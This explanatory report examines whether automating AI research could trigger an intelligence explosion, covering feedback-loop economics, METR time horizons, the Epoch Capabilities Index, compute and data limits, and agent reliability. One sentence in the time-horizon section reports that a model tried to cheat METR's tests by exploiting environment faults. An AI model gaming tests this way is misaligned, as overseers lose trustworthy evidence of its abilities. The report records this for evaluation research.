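# AI futures without an intelligence explosion: limits from compute, data and agent reliability

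## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it means for none to happen

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way and contrasts it with the fast but mostly steady progress of recent years. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models.

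AI systems already do part of the work that would have to speed up in an intelligence explosion. Anthropic reports that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Chan and colleagues, who cite these figures, judge that the resulting productivity gains are not yet strong enough for an explosion. AI could therefore keep helping with AI research, perhaps a great deal, without setting one off. What happens then depends on which input to AI research runs short first.

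### Good's argument and its gap

The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, in a passage reprinted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design one better than itself. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. Ord notes that the argument relies on this process repeating, which Good left implicit: the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on.

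"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good's premises imply that each machine can improve on the last, but not how large each improvement is or how long it takes. Even if AI systems do all the research at a laboratory, their progress could slow down or speed up. Suppose they double their own efficiency in the first year, so the same chips can run twice as many of them. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, the doubled workforce needs eighteen months for the second doubling and even longer for the third. If each takes only one and a half times as much, the second doubling takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and later ones keep getting faster.

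Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) name these distinctions in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. AI research is "automatable" once AI can make technical improvements as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. "Self-sustaining acceleration" is a stronger condition: progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, computing power and all other outside inputs stop growing. Roughly, this requires that a gain in the technology raise the rate of discovery by more than the gain itself. Full automation does not guarantee that, because ideas may get harder to find, or a million AI researchers may have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Ord also shows that growth can approach a vertical line on the graph only if the time for each trip around the loop shrinks towards zero, but frontier training runs can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

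Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean that vertical line, where capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, since the equations would stop fitting reality before then. The looser definition, years of advances within months, is the one observers could check against events. An explosion in this looser sense also differs from self-sustaining acceleration. Progress that sped up by 2% a year with no outside help would be self-sustaining but hardly dramatic for decades. If AI tools spread through laboratories and doubled the pace of progress once, that would be neither self-sustaining nor an explosion.

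### What goes into a better model

Computing power, or "compute", has three uses, which compete for the same chips. Training compute is used for the run that produces the final model, which adjusts billions of internal numbers so that the model predicts its training material better. Experimental compute is used for the trial runs in which researchers test ideas beforehand. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. Inference compute is used to run finished models, for customers or for the laboratory's own staff. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

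A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's performance and its size, training data and training compute. The standard one, Chinchilla (2022), uses data and compute to predict how well a model will do at its basic training task. Broader measures of capability follow a similar pattern, in which equal steps of improvement require multiplying compute by the same factor, so each step takes several times as much compute as the one before.

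Better methods offset some of that cost. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a given level of capability requires. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that matching the text prediction of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, took about one seven-hundredth as much compute in 2026 as it did originally. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain at the frontier range from 2.5-fold to tenfold.

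Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has also contributed a good deal to recent models. The model attempts a task, an automatic check grades the attempt (for example, by running a program's tests), and training reinforces whatever led to success. The method needs no human demonstrations, but it does need quick, reliable checks, which are plentiful in mathematics and programming. Laboratories have used it heavily to train agents, which are AI systems that work on a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser.

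### The time horizon

Cunningham and colleagues remark that the result of all this is notoriously difficult to measure, and both common measures have flaws. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced one of them in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks the model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled human.

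METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR assembles self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. It pays professionals to do most of them and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a human. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

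A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish much faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the project, as a freelance contractor would be, so an employee who knows the code would often be quicker.

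In January 2026, METR recalculated the trend with a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). The last column below is calculated from METR's doubling times.

| Period covered | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The shortest figure should be read with caution because changing the tasks alone moved it by almost three weeks. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Also, only 31 of the new suite's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest.

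Models soon reached the upper limit of this measure. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives only a lower bound for that model's horizon, "at least 16 hours". METR (2026) met a different problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, for example by exploiting faults in the test environment.

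METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new test set includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to an MIT Technology Review report relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

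### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The second yardstick, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), doesn't use human timings. The research institute Epoch AI calculates it by combining scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number per model. No model has taken every test, and old tests stop distinguishing between new models once they all score near the top. Epoch AI therefore uses the results of models that took several tests to work out which tests are harder, and a model earns a higher index value by doing well on the harder ones. Because this value is abstract, Epoch AI also fits a curve for each benchmark that converts it into an expected score.

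Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. Epoch later estimated 14 points a year for the period since late 2024. The scaling relationship that Cunningham and colleagues use implies that ten times the training compute, with unchanged algorithms, adds about 15 points, which is roughly one year's gain at the recent rate.

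Both the 2024 speed-up and the index deserve some suspicion. Epoch AI found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and laboratories have focused their training, so work that is harder to check may not have sped up. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that nobody has a scale on which each point always represents the same increase in ability, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. The index could therefore rise in a straight line while real capabilities are speeding up or slowing down. Small changes in its slope are weak evidence, and a case for an explosion or a slowdown needs large ones.

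### Steady progress, slowdown and plateau

If no explosion happens, the simplest possibility is that the present pace continues, which would still be very fast. A 16-hour horizon that doubled every 196 days would reach about five working weeks after two years. If it doubled every 89 days, it would exceed two working years over the same period.

In a slowdown, frontier models would keep improving, but at a clearly lower rate than in 2024 to 2026, perhaps by seven index points a year instead of fourteen. In a plateau, the frontier would stay roughly where it is, though firms could spend many years putting existing systems to use. People who say AI is "hitting a wall" often don't distinguish between a slowdown and a plateau, and forecasts that "the singularity is not near" are compatible with all three futures.

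How much steady progress would change the world depends on how far benchmark results carry over to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks AI can finish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives him some support. It estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. This suggests that the length of real task they could complete half the time was about two hours or less, far below 16 hours. But the share completed had doubled from 23% in March, so agents were still improving.

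Whether the pace is still steady has been disputed since November 2026. After METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the previous one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

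The finding is weaker than the headline suggests. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI shows a smaller departure, 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz considers the acceleration real and alarming, but he grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI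 in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see an unchanged rate with one jump at Claude Mythos. The fairest reading seems to be that progress at Anthropic did speed up, by an uncertain amount, but there is much less evidence of a speed-up across the whole industry.

Even if AI truly doubled the pace of progress, two years of progress would take one year, which is well short of compressing years into months. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Anyone who expects no explosion can accept that AI already speeds up AI research, but has to explain why the speed-up would level off.

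### What could hold progress back

METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the following twelve months. It had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Over a longer period, there are three main possible obstacles. Computing power could grow more slowly as chips, electricity or the money to pay for them run short. Training data could run short, because people write new text slowly and automatic checks can replace human writing only in some fields. Agents could remain too unreliable to finish long and messy work without people, so the pace would still depend on human time.

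## Why automating AI research may not make progress speed itself up

An intelligence explosion would be driven by a feedback loop in which a better model does more research, the research raises algorithmic efficiency, and this yields a more capable model from the same training compute. The gain can shrink with each cycle.

The same amount of research effort yields less progress over time, mainly because ideas get harder to find. Researchers can make each discovery only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that the field has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, stable growth has required ever more research effort. For AI progress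 to speed itself up, AI systems have to add research effort faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Economists measure the strength of each step in such a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If a 1% rise in efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds 0.25% to research effort, then the rise in efficiency adds 0.5% to research effort.

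Cunningham and colleagues use this to state the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency from each 1% growth in research effort, and it is lower where ideas quickly become harder to find. The response of research effort to capability measures how much more research a laboratory gets done with a better model. The response of capability to efficiency measures how much better a model becomes when more efficient algorithms run on the same chips.

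If the product is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate. If it is below 1, each round of progress contributes less than the next round requires, and progress slows unless outside inputs such as chips and money keep increasing. Those inputs have been increasing very fast, so a product below 1 is compatible with the rapid progress of recent years. The slowdown would start to appear if the supply of either stopped growing.

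### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort. According to one 2024 estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The numbers of staff and chips at frontier laboratories have also roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1.

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how much algorithmic efficiency raises capability. Ten times the training compute adds about 15 points to the index, or 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase. They assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, so they use 6.5.

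They found almost no direct evidence on the remaining factor, how strongly research effort responds to capability, so they treat it as an unknown, x, and solve for it. The product 1 × x × 6.5 exceeds 1 when x is above about 0.15. One additional index point, the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%.

Recent history suggests a smaller effect. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies did not clearly show any productivity gain for engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 0.09 per point. The product is then about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. Reaching the threshold would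 have required an almost twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

All of the inputs are uncertain. The table below varies only the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, using the range of estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, and keeps their values for the other inputs.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Extra effort needed per index point | Product with a fourfold uplift |
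|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

With the highest estimate, the loop already sustains itself. That result is probably too strong, because the tenfold figure is from 2026, when research effort may have been growing more than threefold a year, which would lower the return. No laboratory publishes the spending data needed to settle this. But the table shows that the conclusion depends heavily on a number that experts disagree about widely.

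The fourfold uplift is also very likely an overestimate, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2 to 4% per index point. Because research needs chips as well as people, total research effort also rises proportionally less than staff productivity. But an average over 16 points hides any recent rise in the gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have been worth 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is growing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

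Cunningham and colleagues also describe a second way to estimate the missing number, based on how laboratories spend their money. Data on the trade-off between training and inference suggest that one more index point is worth about as much as running 16 to 35% more copies of the model. The effect on total research effort is smaller, in proportion to the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. By this method, the threshold would be reached only if inference took at least half of all research spending, and they think its share is still low. This result supports the same conclusion as the survey, but only weakly, because the underlying data are from 2023 and combine studies of different tasks.

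### Why another calculation gives a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues reach a far more explosive result, but for a situation in which AI systems already do all AI research. They start from the "returns to research effort", r, which has the same role as the return to research above. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in 2025 from the history of three subfields of AI. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. In two of the three subfields, then, the data are compatible with a value below 1.

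Their model is a standard one from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much faster discoveries come when more researchers work at once, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. After full automation, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises if λ > β, that is, if r = λ/β > 1.

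Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues estimate that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third takes 2.6, and the first nine take about 17 months in total. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

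The 17-month figure is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. If the same series continued, it would fit infinitely many further doublings into less than two more months, so the model must fail at some point. Nobody knows whether that happens before or after the pace reaches tenfold. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must eventually fall below 1. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. Models of this kind usually cap λ at 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, a tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17.

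Ord shows that the prediction of infinite progress at a fixed date depends on the choice of equation. In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential leads to this result. But if the rate of improvement is proportional to A log A, where A is the current level, instead of a power of A, progress eventually outpaces every exponential but remains finite at every date.

The two calculations differ mostly in what they assume about automation. Cunningham and colleagues use a return to research of 1 and Chan and colleagues use about 1.4, but the larger difference is in how much a gain in efficiency adds to research effort. Under full automation, 1% more efficiency is equivalent to 1% more researchers. In the calibration for current systems, it adds only about 0.56% to research effort, because people and experiments still account for most of the research. Multiplying this figure by returns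 of 1.2 to 1.9 gives values between 0.68 and 1.07, mostly below the threshold. The loop could therefore be too weak to make progress speed itself up today, but become strong enough if AI systems take over the remaining work. Anyone who expects no explosion has to argue either that full automation is far off or that something besides labour would then hold research back.

### More researchers or better ones

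In the standard model, twice the efficiency means twice as many researchers, so more researchers can substitute for better ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli distinguishes efficiency gains, which allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips, from capability gains, which allow them to perform a larger share of research tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit the pace of research, while capability gains alone spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a return above 1 on both.

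Using METR's time horizons and published estimates of efficiency, Tadepalli puts the return on capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the return on efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs from their plausible ranges. The rate of efficiency progress, which also changes the result in the table above, mattered most. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency progress was slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it was fastest.

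Ord sees the standard model as something of a lower bound, because it describes an "efficiency explosion" and AI systems could also use their research time to become more intelligent. Tadepalli's argument gives a reason to doubt that bound, because extra copies of an AI system do not help with a task that none of them can do. Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training. Accounting for limited chips could only make acceleration harder, so this omission makes 49% more likely to be too high than too low.

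### Whether research runs out of experiments

If a laboratory gained a huge number of AI researchers but no more experimental compute, the researchers might make up for it by choosing and designing experiments better, or they might mostly wait for compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which is closer to the truth.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and computing power. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of chips caps research effort however many researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find,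 human researchers alone could cause an explosion.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If laboratories responded by buying much more of it per employee, that suggests computing power can substitute for labour. In this first version of the analysis, the elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

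The second version measures computing power by how many experiments near the size of a frontier model it can run. Frontier models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Laboratories kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that people could not replace them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

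The disagreement is over whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. If tests on small models reliably predict results in large ones, the first version is more realistic. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small runs and may get better at it. Unless they do, the bottleneck remains, because extrapolation lets a laboratory run more tests at the start, but the compute needed for each test still rises as frontier models grow. Better algorithms do not remove the bottleneck either, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier models in the same proportion.

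Both estimates are weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The ratio is also disputed, since the 90% estimate for experiments at OpenAI would make it nine to one rather than one to three. The first estimate is sensitive to method. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing power, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

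### Efficiency gains that need larger models

Even a large supply of good ideas may do little without more training compute. Most calculations of an intelligence explosion assume that algorithmic improvements raise efficiency by the same factor for small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

By one influential estimate, better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The improvements also overlapped, so their combined gain was only 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold gain calculated by multiplying their separate effects. Even after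 the team added other studies' estimates for improvements it had not tested, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the size of the models. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer needed about one eighth as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and one twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher level. Extending this trend to the compute that notable models used in 2023 gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which also matters more at large scale, adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct.

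This affects whether research can accelerate with a fixed stock of chips. If one discovery keeps yielding larger savings as models grow, part of the apparent progress from new ideas comes from bigger training runs. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make historical estimates of r too high. Savings that grow with scale also undermine the assumption behind the calibration's figure of 6.5, that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect on capability. They make discovery harder too, because an idea that would greatly improve large models may show little benefit in a small test.

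The evidence has gaps. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's, so the 352-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the scale tested. The reconstruction accounts for a 3,360-fold gain, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. It also ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became central to frontier training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, found that scale-dependent improvements were negligible, but it fitted statistical models to published results, while Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled comparisons. Cunningham and colleagues side with the experiments and regard the simple multiplier as wrong.

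They illustrate the consequence with an extreme case, in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as follows:

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help here only until A catches up with T. After that, capability stays at T² until someone builds more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues give a good reason why the real limit may be less strict. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to train large models. With a fixed supply of chips, human or AI researchers would have a strong incentive to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. Past data cannot show how much they would find, since frontier laboratories have never had to search under that constraint.

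### Temporary growth spurts

AI systems will probably be much better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Suppose that building a model involves two necessary processes, and that their computing costs add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A is given by:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose both processes start at 1, so overall efficiency, A, is 0.5. If AI systems then improve the second process a hundredfold while the first stays the same, A rises only to 0.99. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold improvement, which raises A to 0.91, while the next tenfold adds just 0.08. A 1% improvement in the second process raises A by half a percent at the start but only a hundredth of a percent at the end.

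Some processes have a natural ceiling. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double its speed. Automating that research could therefore produce a burst of rapid progress that doubles efficiency and then stops. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing new architectures.

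They also report a METR experiment that fits this pattern, in which AI agents worked on NanoGPT, a project where people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to human labour fell much more slowly, with each additional 1% of speed costing roughly $2,500. The agents' result comes from a single run on one narrow problem. If it holds more widely, spending more on the same agents would soon stop helping, and further gains would have to come from better agents or from people.

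The twofold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic could be a spurt of this kind or the early part of something longer. The two would look the same as long as the easier process still had room to improve.

### How much research AI systems now do

Measures from inside AI laboratories show automation advancing quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increase is hard to dispute.

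In Tadepalli's model, if AI can perform a share α of research tasks, even unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)). Here σ measures how easily more output on one task makes up for less on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The maximum is about 2.2 times if α is 26%, the figure from Anthropic's index, and about 62 times if α is 80%. Treating the index as α is only a rough approximation, but it shows why the remaining tasks matter so much more than the ones already automated.

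The index, which measures autonomous work, is also hard to reconcile with the survey used for the calibration. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity at about the time the index stood near 1%, presumably because they were counting help with work they still led. The index and the survey can therefore change very differently, and neither measures how much faster the laboratory makes discoveries.

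Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents still can't do much of the company's research without people, and that GPT-6 fails some of its debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Yet models do well on some work that seems to call for judgement. In an Anthropic comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step than human researchers in 64% of cases, up from 50% for 2025 models.

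*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, tested whether AI agents could answer a research question from beginning to end, which is harder than choosing a good next step. The agents were given the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the papers' original authors graded their work. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

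Two papers cannot establish a general limit, and newer models have come out since. The test still has an advantage over most benchmarks, because the graders knew the problem well and the agents could not succeed just by passing an automatic check. If the result is typical, AI systems have removed much of the labour of running experiments, but people still have to work out which experiments would answer the question.

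## How fast computing power can keep growing

A shortage of computing power could hold AI research back even if labour were plentiful, but so far the supply has grown fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report for Google DeepMind, the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The total computing power of the world's AI chips was growing more slowly, at about 2.3-fold a year. Training compute could grow faster than the total because a single run used only about 2.5% of it. If both rates continued, after five to seven years a single run would need every AI chip in the world.

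### Epoch AI's ceilings for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run would be technically feasible in 2030. It measured runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and on that trend the largest run of 2030 would take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI compared this projection with four possible limits.

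To estimate power needs, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained using 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which needed about 1,700 watts each including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts (MW) in total. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. The 2030 run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

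American data centres of all kinds had about 40 GW of power capacity, which Epoch AI expected to reach 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 GW, spread over several sites. This estimate was highly uncertain, with a range of 2 to 45 GW.

The run would also need almost 20 million chips as powerful as the H100. Since one laboratory might get a fifth of world production, manufacturers would have to make about 100 million. The bottlenecks in production were packaging, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins processors and memory into a single unit, and the manufacture of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI expected output to grow by 30 to 100% a year, and its median projection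 allowed a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, more than four times the target.

The data limit follows from the Chinchilla scaling law, under which a model should be trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of its adjustable numbers. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, enough at that ratio to train a model with 25 trillion adjustable numbers in a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Images and video could raise this limit a great deal, but their value as training material is very uncertain.

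Latency is the delay while signals travel between chips. During training, chips process a batch of text together, exchange results and update the model before starting the next batch. Beyond a certain size, larger batches help little, so a large run needs many batches one after another, each with its own delay. Epoch AI gave the example of data centres connected by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Signals would take 110 milliseconds to travel for each update, so a 300-day run could fit about 240 million updates. That is enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP, far above the target.

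| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacture | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that 2 × 10^29 FLOP was feasible, and that power would probably be the first limit and chips the second. Its estimates span wide ranges, however. If power allowed only 2 × 10^28 FLOP, fourfold annual growth would reach the limit in 2028 instead of 2030.

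The faster training runs grow, the sooner they would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Suppose the largest run in mid-2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the target is 400 times as large. At fivefold growth a year, that increase would take ln 400 ÷ ln 5, or about 3.7 years, until early 2029. At fourfold growth, it would take 4.3 years. If training runs grew only as fast as the world's total computing power, 2.3-fold a year, it would take 7.2 years, until 2032.

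### What has changed since 2024

The assumption that runs would become three times as long now looks doubtful. A laboratory that trains for too long risks losing to a competitor that starts later with better chips and algorithms. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier training has settled at around two months, which is no longer than the 72 days Meta spent training Llama. If runs don't get longer, the target needs about 17 GW by the 2024 calculation, instead of 6 GW. *AI in 2030* projects about 10 GW for a run half as large as the target.

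In another analysis, Epoch AI found that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. The two findings differ on the recent past, but both suggest that longer runs will soon add little. Longer training has provided about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, so laboratories would have to buy chips even faster to maintain that growth.

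Epoch AI has also become less worried about power. It previously thought companies would probably get the chips and capital they needed but could run short of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. By December 2025, it was arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought, according to its *AI energy use*. It had also outlined a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

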